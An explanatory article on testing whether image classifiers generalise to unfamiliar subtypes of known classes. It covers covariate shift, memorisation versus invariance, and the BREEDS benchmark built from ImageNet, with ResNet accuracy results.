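# Testing whether classifiers generalise to new kinds of instances within known classes

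## What does it mean to test a classifier on new kinds of a known class?

A classifier is a program that takes an item, such as a photograph, a sentence or a medical scan, and gives it a label from a fixed list. Each item is called an instance, and each label stands for a class, such as "dog" or "cat". Developers train a classifier rather than writing its rules by hand. They collect instances with correct labels and adjust the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as often as possible.

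A classifier is useful only if it also works on instances outside its training data, an ability that researchers call generalisation. These instances can be new in several ways. For example, a classifier's training photographs of dogs might show only poodles and terriers. Another photograph of a poodle, a photograph of a Dalmatian and a pencil sketch of a poodle would all be new to it, and the right label for each would be "dog". The new poodle photograph would closely resemble many training pictures, but the Dalmatian and the sketch would not. A test of generalisation to new kinds of instances uses items like the Dalmatian and the sketch, while keeping the same classes as in training.

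### The random split

Developers usually take a classifier's training and test data from the same collection. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled photographs of cats and dogs. She shuffles them, trains the classifier on 8,000 and tests it on the other 2,000. It was not trained on those 2,000, so it cannot get them right by having stored those exact files.

Shuffling also makes the two piles alike. If 30% of the dogs in the collection are terriers, then about 30% of the dogs in each pile are terriers, and the same goes for backgrounds, cameras and the websites that supplied the pictures. Rare breeds are split the same way, so if the collection has 50 Dalmatians, about 40 will go into training and 10 into the test. A random split will therefore almost never test the classifier on a breed that was missing from training, unless that breed is very rare in the collection.

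Theorists state this likeness as the assumption that training and test items are independent draws from the same distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), calls it the closed-world assumption. Accuracy on the 2,000 photographs is a fair estimate of accuracy in use as long as this assumption holds, but it no longer holds once someone photographs a Dalmatian.

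### Covariate shift

The usual way to describe the change needs two pieces of notation. Write X for an input, here a picture, and Y for its correct label. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, or how common each kind of picture is. P(Y|X), read as "the probability of Y given X", is the labelling rule: for a particular picture, how probable each label is. A sharp photograph of a terrier has probability 1 of being a dog. A blurred shape at the far end of a field might have probability 0.6 of being a dog and 0.4 of being a cat. Multiplying the two gives the joint distribution of pictures and labels:

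P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X)

In covariate shift, P(X) differs between training and test while P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable). *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives differences between scanners as a common cause in hospitals. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of training on photographs of dogs and testing on drawings of them. The Dalmatian example also fits the definition, because pictures of Dalmatians are absent from training and common in the test, but the correct label for them is "dog" throughout. In concept shift, by contrast, the labelling rule changes, as it would if people began to call foxes dogs.

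A classifier can fail on a new kind of instance even if the labelling rule stays the same. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that covariate shift in theory leaves the best possible classifier unchanged, but that training may no longer lead to it. Training minimises the average error over the training pictures, which include no Dalmatians. If two classifiers agree on every poodle, terrier and cat but disagree on Dalmatians, their training scores are identical, so the training data give no reason to prefer the one that labels Dalmatians correctly. The outcome depends on which features the classifier came to rely on, since the shape of a muzzle carries over from poodles to Dalmatians but a curly coat does not.

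Valdenegro-Toro describes missing breeds as "holes" in the training data and says failure outside the training data is almost guaranteed. The argument above supports only a weaker claim. A classifier trained on poodles and terriers may fail on Dalmatians, but it will not necessarily do so, and how often this happens has to be measured.

If the training distribution gives Dalmatians no probability, it contains no rule for labelling them, so the claim that P(Y|X) "stays the same" is undefined for them. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) addresses this by pairing training inputs with test inputs and comparing the labels within each pair, which is possible even when the two sets of inputs do not overlap. It forms the pairs by optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions that keeps the total distance between paired inputs small. In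 practice, a test designer can rely on a source outside the training data, such as a panel of people or a written definition, to establish that Dalmatians are dogs. This source is called the oracle, and the test is only as reliable as the labels it gives.

The definition also does not specify the size of a shift. Gabetni and colleagues separate "near" from "far" covariate shift, but say the distinction mainly reflects difficulty and is not a strict measurement. Moving from photos of poodles to photos of Dalmatians is probably a smaller shift than moving to pencil sketches of poodles, but there is no agreed unit for comparing them. A sketch of a Dalmatian combines both shifts, so if the classifier gets it wrong, that error alone does not show whether the breed or the drawing style caused it.

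### Source, target and relative accuracy

The Dalmatian example comes from Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, who built a set of tests by keeping some subtypes of each class out of training. They call the distribution behind the training data the source and the deliberately different one the target. Source accuracy is accuracy on new items drawn like the training data, which is what a random split measures. Target accuracy is accuracy on the varied test set. Relative accuracy is the second number divided by the first:

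relative accuracy = target accuracy ÷ source accuracy

Suppose classifier A correctly labels 900 of 1,000 new poodle, terrier and cat pictures, and 630 of 1,000 pictures in a test set with unfamiliar breeds. Its source accuracy is 90%, its target accuracy is 63% and its relative accuracy is 0.70. Classifier B gets 800 and 600 right, so its source accuracy is 80%, its target accuracy is 60% and its relative accuracy is 0.75. A is still more accurate on the test set with unfamiliar breeds, although B retains a larger share of its source accuracy.

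Santurkar and colleagues used the ratio because they were comparing training methods, which can change source accuracy as well as target accuracy. But the ratio can mislead without the raw accuracies. A program that guesses between two equally common classes scores about 50% on both sets, which gives it a relative accuracy of about 1.

### Neighbouring tests

Several other tests also give a classifier something unfamiliar, and researchers often discuss them together. The table compares them for the same cat-and-dog classifier.

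| Test item | Correct answer | What the item tests |
|---|---|---|
| New photograph of a poodle | Dog | Ordinary generalisation |
| Photograph of a Dalmatian | Dog | Generalisation to a new subtype |
| Pencil sketch of a poodle | Dog | Generalisation to a new style |
| Photograph of a poodle with added blur | Dog | Resistance to corruption |
| Photograph of a fox | None of the above | Detection of unknown classes |
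| Photograph of a fox, with a description of foxes supplied | Fox | Zero-shot learning |

Detecting unknown classes is called open-set recognition or out-of-distribution detection. In the task described by Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) in *Open-Set Recognition*, some test images come from the classes in the training data and others come from new classes. For each image, the classifier returns its usual probabilities over the known classes, plus a score for whether the image belongs to any of them. A low score means that it belongs to none. The fox and the Dalmatian are both unfamiliar, but only the fox should get a low score. A classifier that rejected everything unfamiliar would be right to reject foxes but would also reject Dalmatians, which belong to a known class.

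The same photograph can have opposite correct answers in the two kinds of test. Vaze and colleagues split a collection of 200 bird species, using 100 for training and treating the other 100 as unknown classes. *SmoothOperator* (2026) still uses this split. Each species is a separate class, so the classifier should refuse to label a held-out species. If the class is "bird" instead, the 100 held-out species become new subtypes, and refusing to label them is an error.

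There is evidence that a system can have one of these abilities without the other. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, ran nine detection algorithms on 13 classifier designs and found the algorithms more sensitive to covariate shift than to new classes. In one demonstration they zoomed an ordinary photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's label did not change, but two of the detectors rated the picture as more foreign, and its ranking fell by 38.4% and 39.6%. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) similarly reports that the leading detectors of the time could easily reject members of known classes when their appearance had changed.

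Researchers disagree about how much an input's appearance can change before a classifier should no longer be expected to label it correctly. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) argues that a blurry dog is still a dog and the classifier should label it as one. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that changes in appearance range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that a classifier should refuse inputs at the severe end of that range. Both positions are compatible with testing on a new kind of dog, such as Dalmatians. An item belongs in a generalisation test only if a correct label can still reasonably be expected.

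In zero-shot learning, a classifier must name classes that had no examples in training. This is possible only with extra information about the new classes. For example, a program that has learned to recognise horses might recognise a zebra if it also has the description "a striped horse". The Dalmatian test doesn't require this extra information, because "dog" was one of the training labels and the program had plenty of examples of dogs. Santurkar and colleagues likewise distinguish zero-shot learning, which involves new classes, from their own tests, which use new subpopulations of the same classes.

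Corruption tests alter the picture without changing the object in it. CIFAR-10C, which appears in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), applies a range of corruptions at several severities to pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Adversarial tests also start from an existing picture, but they search for a small change to its pixels that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Both kinds of test keep the same poodle in the same pose, so a classifier may pass them and still have learned that dogs have curly coats. Santurkar and colleagues tried training methods designed to resist noise and adversarial changes, but relative accuracy on unfamiliar subtypes improved by at most a few percentage points.

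Corrupted pictures, sketches and Dalmatians all count as covariate shift. Yang, Zhou and colleagues list both adversarial examples and changes of style under that term. A paper may therefore report "robustness to covariate shift" after testing only blur and noise, so readers need to check which inputs changed and how.

### Two meanings of "semantic"

Semantic variation is a change in an instance's subtype, shape, style or appearance that leaves its correct class unchanged. Going from a poodle to a Dalmatian is semantic variation within "dog", and so is going from a photograph to a sketch. In work on out-of-distribution detection, the similar phrase "semantic shift" usually means the introduction of new classes instead.

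Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, give the clearest example of the detection usage. They divided the classes of an image collection into two groups, A and B, and used photographs and sketches of each. Only photographs from group A counted as familiar. Photographs from group B were a semantic shift, because their classes were new. Sketches from group A were a *non-semantic* shift, because only the form of the picture had changed. Sketches from group B combined the two shifts. So a sketch of a dog, which is semantic variation in the sense above, is a clear case of non-semantic shift for Hsu and colleagues. Vaze and colleagues use "axis of semantic variation" in yet another sense, to mean the differences between bird species, where each species is a separate class.

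Detection papers don't use "semantic shift" uniformly either. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies it to a changed relationship between inputs and labels, which is closer to concept shift, and *Position* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in prediction, treats "semantic shift" and "concept shift" as equivalent. The surest way to avoid confusion is to ignore the name of the shift and check whether the correct label for each test item was already on the classifier's list.

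It can be unclear whether an instance belongs to a new class or is a new kind of a known one. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles, which may have learned to tell animals from vehicles. A photograph of a cat belongs to a new class if the label means "dog", but is a new kind of a known class if the label means "animal". The line between background and subject can also depend on the dataset. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that beach and snow, which might be only backgrounds in some datasets, are classes in the large image collection ImageNet-21K. A test designer therefore has to decide what each label covers before choosing unfamiliar instances, and people do not always agree on which changes leave an instance in the same class.

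## Why can a classifier that memorises pass an ordinary test?

A test set of unfamiliar breeds or drawings takes far more work to build than a random split, but it is worth building because a classifier can score well on a random split by memorising. Such a classifier stores its training items and labels a new item correctly only when that item closely resembles a stored one. Developers usually want invariance instead, meaning that the classifier's output stays the same when a given factor of the input changes. For example, a classifier invariant to coat gives a dog the same label whether its coat is curly, smooth or spotted.

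The argument for varied test sets has three premises:

1. A memorising classifier is accurate only near its training items.
2. A random split places most test items near training items.
3. A classifier with the right invariance stays accurate far from its training items, as long as the new items differ from the old ones in a factor that it ignores.

A memorising classifier can score well on a random split if it is accurate near its training items and the test items are close to them. A classifier with the right invariance also scores well, so a developer cannot tell the two apart by ordinary accuracy. A test set far from the training items should distinguish them, because only the memorising classifier should fail on it.

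### A lookup and a rule

In an invented example, two scores from 0 to 10 describe each animal, one for muzzle length and one for coat curliness. A typical cat in the training data scores 3 for muzzle and 1 for coat, or (3, 1). A typical terrier is at (6, 7) and a typical poodle at (7, 9). The training data contain no other dog breeds.

One classifier is a nearest-neighbour lookup. It stores all 8,000 training animals and gives a new animal the label of the closest one by straight-line distance. The other stores no animals and labels a new one "dog" if its muzzle score is above 5 and "cat" otherwise.

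A new poodle at (7, 8) is 1 unit from the typical poodle and about 8 from the typical cat, so both classifiers output "dog". A Dalmatian has a long muzzle and a smooth coat, which puts it at (7, 1). That is 4 units from the typical cat, 6.1 from the typical terrier and 8 from the typical poodle. The lookup therefore outputs "cat", while the rule still outputs "dog".

Suppose both classifiers take an ordinary test and then a test with unfamiliar breeds, and that a few odd-looking animals defeat each of them. They might get these numbers right:

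| Test items | Lookup | Muzzle rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random split: 2,000 animals | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Varied test: 500 cats | 475 | 475 |
| Varied test: 200 dogs of new curly-coated breeds | 190 | 190 |
| Varied test: 300 dogs of new smooth-coated breeds | 15 | 285 |
| Varied test: all 1,000 animals | 680 | 950 |

The lookup and the rule both score 95% on the random split. On the varied test, the lookup falls to 68%, a relative accuracy of 0.72, while the rule stays at 95%.

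The lookup does well on the new curly-coated breeds because they are close to the stored poodles. A breed left out of training can therefore still be close to the training data.

Distance also depends on what the lookup compares. If it compared only muzzles, the Dalmatian would match the typical poodle exactly and the lookup would pass. A system that stores every training item can therefore have an invariance if its measure of similarity ignores the right factor. The same issue arises with image classifiers, which represent each picture as a list of numbers called an embedding. Two pictures can be close in one model's embedding and far apart in another's.

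### How much do ordinary scores depend on resemblance?

Psychologists encountered this ambiguity in people long before today's classifiers. In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele published *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas*, a study of how people learn categories of dot patterns. In experiments of this type, the researcher places dots at random to make a prototype, then shifts each dot slightly to make variations. Participants learn to sort the variations into categories without seeing the prototypes. In a classroom version from the textbook publisher Macmillan, they then sort the three prototypes mixed in with new random patterns. The abstract of the 1968 paper opens with the earlier finding that people can learn such categories without having seen the prototype.

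Some psychologists concluded that people work out the prototype and compare new patterns with it. Others replied that people might simply store the variations. Success on the prototype fits both accounts, because the prototype lies at the centre of its variations and so resembles many stored patterns at once. *Distinguishing Prototype-Based and Exemplar-Based Processes in Dot-Pattern Category Learning* points out that the accounts differ over patterns at other distances from the centre. As distance increases, patterns should seem only slightly less typical if people compare them with the stored variations, but much less typical if people compare them with the prototype. A researcher therefore needs test patterns at several distances to choose between the accounts.

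Thornton (1999), in *Virtual Seens and the Frequently Used Dataset*, warned that a test case can be technically new yet almost identical to a training case. In his example, the two cases differed in only one value, 8.342 versus 8.343, so a program that had stored the training case had "virtually seen" the test case. Thornton proposed running a nearest-neighbour lookup on the same split and subtracting its accuracy from the classifier's. He tried this on 16 datasets then in common use, with two thirds of each for training. C4.5, a well-known decision-tree learner, beat the lookup by only about 0.3 of a percentage point on average and did worse than it on seven of the datasets.

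Thornton concluded that these datasets did not substantively test generalisation. His subtraction probably overcorrects, because a lookup can also be right when the closest training case is fairly distant. He found that the lookup stayed accurate on most of the datasets even with very small training sets, and attributed this to unusually clean separation between the classes.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, looked for test images with duplicates in the training set in CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100. For each of the 10,000 test images in each collection, they used a trained network's embedding to find the most similar training image, then inspected the pairs by eye. They counted as duplicates copies, differently processed versions of the same shot, and pictures so alike that the difference shows only at a second glance.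 They found duplicates for 286 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100.

A standard network misclassified none of the duplicated images in the CIFAR-10 test set, but 5.3% of the test set overall. On CIFAR-100, its error was 2.9% on the duplicates and 26.1% overall. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with fresh images, the average error of six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The duplicates had therefore inflated the scores, but replacing them hardly changed the ranking of the networks. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) used much larger training collections and found that near-duplicates barely affected its results.

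Resemblance can also help when no duplicate exists. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how far a correct answer depends on one training item. They define the memorisation of training item *i* as a difference between two probabilities:

memorisation of *i* = P(correct on *i*, trained with *i*) − P(correct on *i*, trained without *i*)

A value near 1 means that the classifier gets the item right only if that item was in its training data. Replacing "correct on *i*" with "correct on test item *j*" gives the influence of *i* on *j*. Feldman and Zhang estimated these values for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, by training 2,000 networks, each on a different random 70% of the training images. For each image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not.

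They looked for training images with a memorisation value of at least 0.25 that also raised the chance of a correct answer on at least one test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. In ImageNet, 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, depended on memorised images in this way, and 1,298 of them depended on just one. In CIFAR-100 the share was 8.88%. Removing the influential training images from CIFAR-100 cut accuracy on the affected test images from 72.1% to 45.4%.

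The strongest influences nearly always came from near-duplicates or from photographs in the same series. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and in most of those the training and test images looked alike but didn't come from the same series. The percentages are probably a lower bound on how many test images a network gets right because they resemble training images. If a test image resembles five training images, removing any one of them may make little difference.

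### Do neural networks memorise?

A lookup memorises by design, but most current image classifiers are neural networks, whose stored numbers don't correspond to individual training items in any obvious way. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that such networks can memorise a whole training set. They replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with a random one, leaving no rule to learn. A network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give, whereas the same network trained on the true labels scored 85.75%. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

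So perfect training accuracy is no evidence that a classifier has learned anything general. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the resulting puzzle for theorists, which is that training error is low with either set of labels and only the test error differs. The experiment does not show that a network trained on true labels memorises, because the network might find a rule when one exists.

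In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same random labels for CIFAR-10, each from a different random starting point. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, they grew more confident as training went on but disagreed more and more. Twenty networks trained on the true labels largely agreed even on new images. The memorising networks would also have agreed on new images if they had all copied the label of the closest training image by some shared measure of similarity, so a nearest-neighbour lookup is only a rough model of how a network memorises. These were small networks on an artificial task, and agreement is a limited sign of learning because networks that share a shortcut would also agree.

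Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that a network can memorise individual images while learning their true labels. They also gave every ImageNet training image a random label, with 100,000 possible values, and added one layer to the network to predict it. Only this layer learned from the random labels. By the end of training it predicted about 70% of them, which it could do only if the network's embedding had kept details specific to individual images.

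### Why some memorisation helps

Becker and colleagues tried to stop a network from memorising by penalising it whenever the extra layer succeeded. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5% on ImageNet, but fell on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images per class. On a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, the network could no longer predict the classes that had few training images.

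Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) offers a theory that fits this pattern. It treats each class as a mixture of subtypes, as "bird" is a mixture of species seen from various angles and in various settings. A few subtypes are common and many are rare, so a training set will contain some subtypes only once. Suppose one Dalmatian appears among 8,000 training photographs. If Dalmatians make up about 1 in 8,000 pictures overall, storing that photograph and its label will help the classifier label later Dalmatians, but storing it won't help if the photograph is an outlier that will never recur. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the best policy is to store both kinds of example.

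One rare subtype hardly affects accuracy, but many rare subtypes together can. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 training items, in which the second most common subtype is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training items would each be the only example of their subtype. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error would be about 15%, and a classifier that failed to fit these items would have an error about 7 percentage points higher.

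The same reasoning covers some labelling mistakes. *SoK* (2023) notes that a mislabelled item and a useful example of a rare subtype look statistically the same during training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. The evidence from uneven class sizes is indirect because it concerns rare classes rather than the rare subtypes within a class that Feldman's theory describes.

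Feldman's theory assumes that a classifier may be unable to label a subtype accurately until it has seen at least one example of it. A test with held-out subtypes measures how far this is true of a particular classifier. It also removes the benefit of memorising rare examples, because the training data contain none from the held-out subtypes. A classifier that scores low on such a test can therefore still perform well in use, if its training data cover most of the subtypes that users will meet.

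### Other explanations for a pass or a failure

A classifier can pass a varied test without having learned what defines the class. If dogs in the training photographs usually stand on grass and cats usually lie on sofas, the classifier might rely on the background. The background is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. Testing the classifier on a new breed, such as Dalmatians, would not expose the shortcut if the dogs were still on grass.

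In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to identify which of three large web collections a photograph came from. It was right on 84.7% of held-out photographs, while 20 volunteers averaged 45.4% and guessing would give 33.3%. As a control, they drew three sets at random from a single collection. A network could memorise which set each training image belonged to with 100% accuracy, but it did no better than guessing on held-out images. The real collections must therefore differ in ways that carry over to new photographs. If most of the dogs in a dataset come from one source and most of the cats from another, a classifier could use such differences between the sources to tell dogs from cats, and testing it on new breeds from the same sources would not reveal this.

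Memorisation can also help a shortcut to persist. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) simulated a task like telling cows from camels when 90% of the cows are on grass and 90% of the camels are on sand. The classifier learned the background first, because it was easier, and then used irrelevant details to memorise the exceptions. This left no training errors from which it could learn to tell the animals themselves apart. When Bayat and colleagues removed the irrelevant details, the classifier could not memorise the exceptions, and it learned the animals.

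They report a similar weakness in classifiers trained in the standard way on real images. On Waterbirds, which places land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, average accuracy was 97.3%, but accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 72.6%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the corresponding figures were 95.6% and 47.2%.

The premise that memorising classifiers are accurate only near their training items also has an exception. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add up the values of three pictured symbols. Ten symbols appeared only once each in training. The test examples contained two of these together, which put them far from every training example. A network that processed the three pictures separately and then added the results had a test loss of 0.18 (lower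 is better), compared with 2.87 when a training penalty prevented memorisation. A network that mixed the pictures from its first layer had a loss of about 23 either way. The successful network had memorised the parts and combined them correctly. Each part was still an exact copy of a training picture, so the premise still holds for the parts.

A failure can also have more than one explanation. Suppose the invented example had a third classifier, which outputs "dog" whenever the coat score is above 4. It stores only that number, so it has not memorised any animals. But it misses nearly all the smooth-coated dogs, and it could easily match the lookup's 95% on the random split and 68% on the varied test. Its failure shows that it lacks invariance to coat. Image classifiers often rely on texture as a shortcut, which can make them fail on drawings in the same way.

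Test items close to the training data can help to distinguish the lookup from the coat rule. If the training set includes one correctly labelled curly-coated cat, the lookup will label a near-copy of it correctly, but the coat rule will output "dog". Chaibub Neto (2018) developed a test on roughly this principle in *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. He made altered copies of the training images by shuffling 5% or 10% of their pixels, so that the copies shared only some of the originals' structure. He then fitted a simple second classifier to a trained network's embeddings of the original images, once with the true labels and many times with shuffled labels.

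If the second classifier beats chance on the altered copies even with shuffled labels, the network's embedding must have kept details of individual images. If it does even better with the true labels, the network has also learned something about the classes. Networks trained to tell pullovers from coats showed both effects. Those designed for images seemed to memorise more than the simpler ones, yet they were more accurate on new images.

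The scores depend on how many pixels the tester shuffles, so they are useful mainly for comparing networks. The method also detected "learning" in networks trained on pure noise, which performed at chance on new items. A positive result therefore doesn't show that a network has learned an invariance that would help it classify new kinds of instances.

### Measuring invariance directly

Accuracy on a varied test set is indirect evidence of invariance. A more direct approach is to take pairs of items that differ in one factor and count how often the classifier's output stays the same:

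invariance to a factor = pairs with the same output ÷ all pairs

In the invented example, we can lower the typical poodle's coat score from 9 to 7, 5, 3 and 1 while keeping its muzzle score at 7. Comparing each altered animal with the original gives four pairs. The muzzle rule outputs "dog" every time, so its invariance to coat is 100%. The lookup switches to "cat" only at a coat score of 1, so its invariance is 75%. The coat rule switches at 3, so its invariance is 50%. The lookup and the coat rule had the same accuracy on both tests, but they respond differently as the coat changes.

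This measure can also reveal instability that accuracy doesn't capture. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier is given a photograph and a matching sketch of each of 100 dogs, and gets 80 of the photographs and 80 of the sketches right. Its relative accuracy is 1.00, which suggests that the change of style made no difference. If it missed the same 20 dogs both times, its output never changed and its invariance to style is 100%. If it missed 20 dogs as photographs and a different 20 as sketches, its output changed for 40 dogs and its invariance is only 60%.

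A tester can calculate invariance without knowing the correct label for any item, as long as they are confident that the change doesn't alter the class. Because it ignores correct labels, invariance cannot replace accuracy, and a program that outputs "dog" for everything is perfectly invariant. The calculation also requires matched pairs. A designer can make these for style or background by redrawing a picture or moving the animal to a new scene. Breed is harder, since a photograph of a poodle has no natural counterpart that differs only in showing a Dalmatian. Tests with held-out subtypes therefore generally have to rely on accuracy.

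## How are whole subtypes of a class held out?

To keep every Dalmatian out of training, a designer has to know which dog photographs show Dalmatians. Most collections record only the label the classifier will predict, and adding finer labels to hundreds of thousands of pictures by hand would be slow. Santurkar and colleagues avoided this work by starting from ImageNet, whose labels are already very fine. It has labels for more than a hundred dog breeds, for example, but none for dogs in general. They merged these fine labels into broader classes and kept the originals as a record of each picture's subtype.

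### From labels to a split

The BREEDS procedure has five steps:

1. Arrange the existing labels in a tree, with broad groups near the root and the original labels at the tips.
2. Choose a depth in the tree. Each group at that depth becomes a class, or "superclass".
3. Draw the same number of subtypes at random for each class, leaving out any class that has too few.
4. Split each class's subtypes at random into two equal halves, one for the source and one for the target.
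5. Train a classifier on the source half, using only the superclass labels. Then measure its accuracy on new photographs of the source subtypes and on photographs of the target subtypes.

Bears are one of the 17 classes in the Living-17 task. The random split put sloth bears and American black bears in the source, and brown bears and polar bears in the target. Each subtype has about 1,300 training photographs and 50 test photographs, so the classifier trains on about 2,600 pictures labelled "bear". The source test has 100 new pictures of sloth bears and black bears, and the target test has 100 pictures of brown bears and polar bears.

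Both kinds of bear in the training data are usually black. A classifier could use black fur as a shortcut, which would work on the source test but fail on polar bears. The training data also includes Arctic foxes, labelled "fox", so a classifier that relied heavily on colour might label a polar bear as a fox. A classifier that relied on the shape of the head and body would be more likely to label it correctly.

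The training and test halves come from the same collection, so they should differ little in cameras, websites or labelling procedure. The designer also knows exactly which subtypes changed, whereas a newly collected test set may differ from the training data in ways nobody intended. The drawback of using one collection is that a shortcut, such as a typical background, can work equally well in both halves.

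### Repairing WordNet

ImageNet's labels already belong to WordNet, a database that organises English words into a hierarchy by meaning. Santurkar and colleagues could not use this hierarchy unchanged, because words with related meanings don't always name things that look alike. For example, WordNet places both "umbrella" and "roof" under "covering", but a classifier trained on umbrellas would have no visual basis for putting roofs in the same class.

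WordNet is also much more detailed in some places than in others. Its "dog" branch is 25 times the size of its "cat" branch, so groups at the same depth can differ greatly in breadth. An earlier automatic grouping of WordNet had "organism", which includes the whole animal kingdom, alongside the much narrower "produce". Some entries also have several parents. In that grouping, "covering" and "commodity" shared 49 ImageNet labels, including "bow tie", so a photograph of a bow tie would have had two correct answers.

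Santurkar and colleagues rebuilt the hierarchy by hand. They deleted abstract groups such as "covering" and moved their members to other groups. They also removed redundant levels and added new ones, so that groups of similar breadth, such as "dog", "cat" and "flower", are at the same depth. They dropped the labels that fitted nowhere, and every remaining entry has a single parent.

Some of the resulting groups are still debatable. The tasks count a punching bag as a ball, a parking meter as a timepiece and a knee pad as footwear. If a classifier trained on digital watches and stopwatches fails on parking meters, the failure may be due more to the grouping than to the classifier. Applying the method to another collection requires a hierarchy of its labels and someone to check it. If no hierarchy exists, a person can group the labels by hand, and the effort depends on the number of labels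 rather than pictures.

### The four tasks and the human baseline

Santurkar and colleagues built four tasks from the repaired hierarchy. In each one, half of every class's subtypes are in the source and half in the target.

| Task | Classes | Subtypes per class | Subtypes in total | Example classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | 260 | Mammal, furniture |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | 240 | Fruit, carnivore |
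| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | 68 | Ape, bear |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 | 104 | Fence, ball |

The classes in Entity-13 are very broad. Its source mammals include a tiger, a hippopotamus and a dugong, and its target mammals include a llama, an armadillo and a pug.

A test like this is fair only if the source and target halves recognisably belong to the same class. To check, Santurkar and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw two groups of 20 source photographs, one group per class, without class names, and then sorted 12 new photographs into the two groups. The new photographs showed the source subtypes in some trials and the target subtypes in others. Three people completed each trial, and each class was paired with three other classes chosen at random.

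People were only slightly less accurate on the target subtypes than on the source subtypes. For Entity-30 and Living-17, the difference was within the margin of error. People were also more accurate with the repaired groups than with groups taken directly from WordNet, even on the source subtypes, which is evidence that the repair improved the groups.

To compare networks with these participants, Santurkar and colleagues gave the networks the same kind of two-way choice. The best network did better than the participants on the source subtypes but worse on the target subtypes.

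The comparison favours people in one respect, because they can use prior knowledge. Santurkar and colleagues withheld the class names so that participants would have to rely on the pictures alone, but an adult who sees 20 black bears will probably recognise them as bears, and already knows that polar bears are bears. The study therefore shows that people can do the task, but not that the 20 photographs contain enough information to do it.

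### How far accuracy falls

For networks choosing among all the classes, accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. The table gives results for ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

| Task | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Relative accuracy | Target accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 0.68 | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 0.57 | 77.6% |
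| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 0.63 | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 0.47 | 76.6% |

Networks with higher source accuracy generally kept a larger share of that accuracy on the target. The tasks are hard to compare because they differ in the number of classes, the number of training pictures and the breadth of each class.

For the last column, Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer on photographs of the target subtypes. This layer turns the network's embedding of a picture into a score for each class. The large recovery suggests that the embedding already held much of the information needed to classify the unfamiliar subtypes, but that the original last layer did not use it well. Networks trained entirely on the target subtypes did better still, so the embedding was also part of the problem.

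The retrained scores no longer measure generalisation to unfamiliar subtypes, because the last layer has been trained on those subtypes. The scores are probably a little too high as well, since Santurkar and colleagues used test accuracy to choose the learning rate, a setting that controls how fast the layer changes.

Changes to the original training helped much less. On Living-17, blanking out a random block of some training pictures raised the target accuracy of ResNet-18, a smaller network, from 58.2% to 59.6%, which is within the margin of error. Adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to cause mistakes, raised ResNet-50's relative accuracy on Entity-13 from 0.68 to 0.70.

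Santurkar and colleagues also trained networks on photographs restyled to make texture unreliable, so that the networks would rely more on shape. ResNet-18's target accuracy on Living-17 fell to 44.0%. They suggest that texture may be an important feature for these tasks, which seems plausible for animals, since a whole class often shares fur or scales. But source accuracy also fell, from 92.0% to 79.2%, so part of the drop in target accuracy may come from training on restyled pictures and testing on ordinary ones.

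### Newer models on the same tasks

The four tasks remain in use. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) includes all of them and tests familiar and novel subtypes separately.

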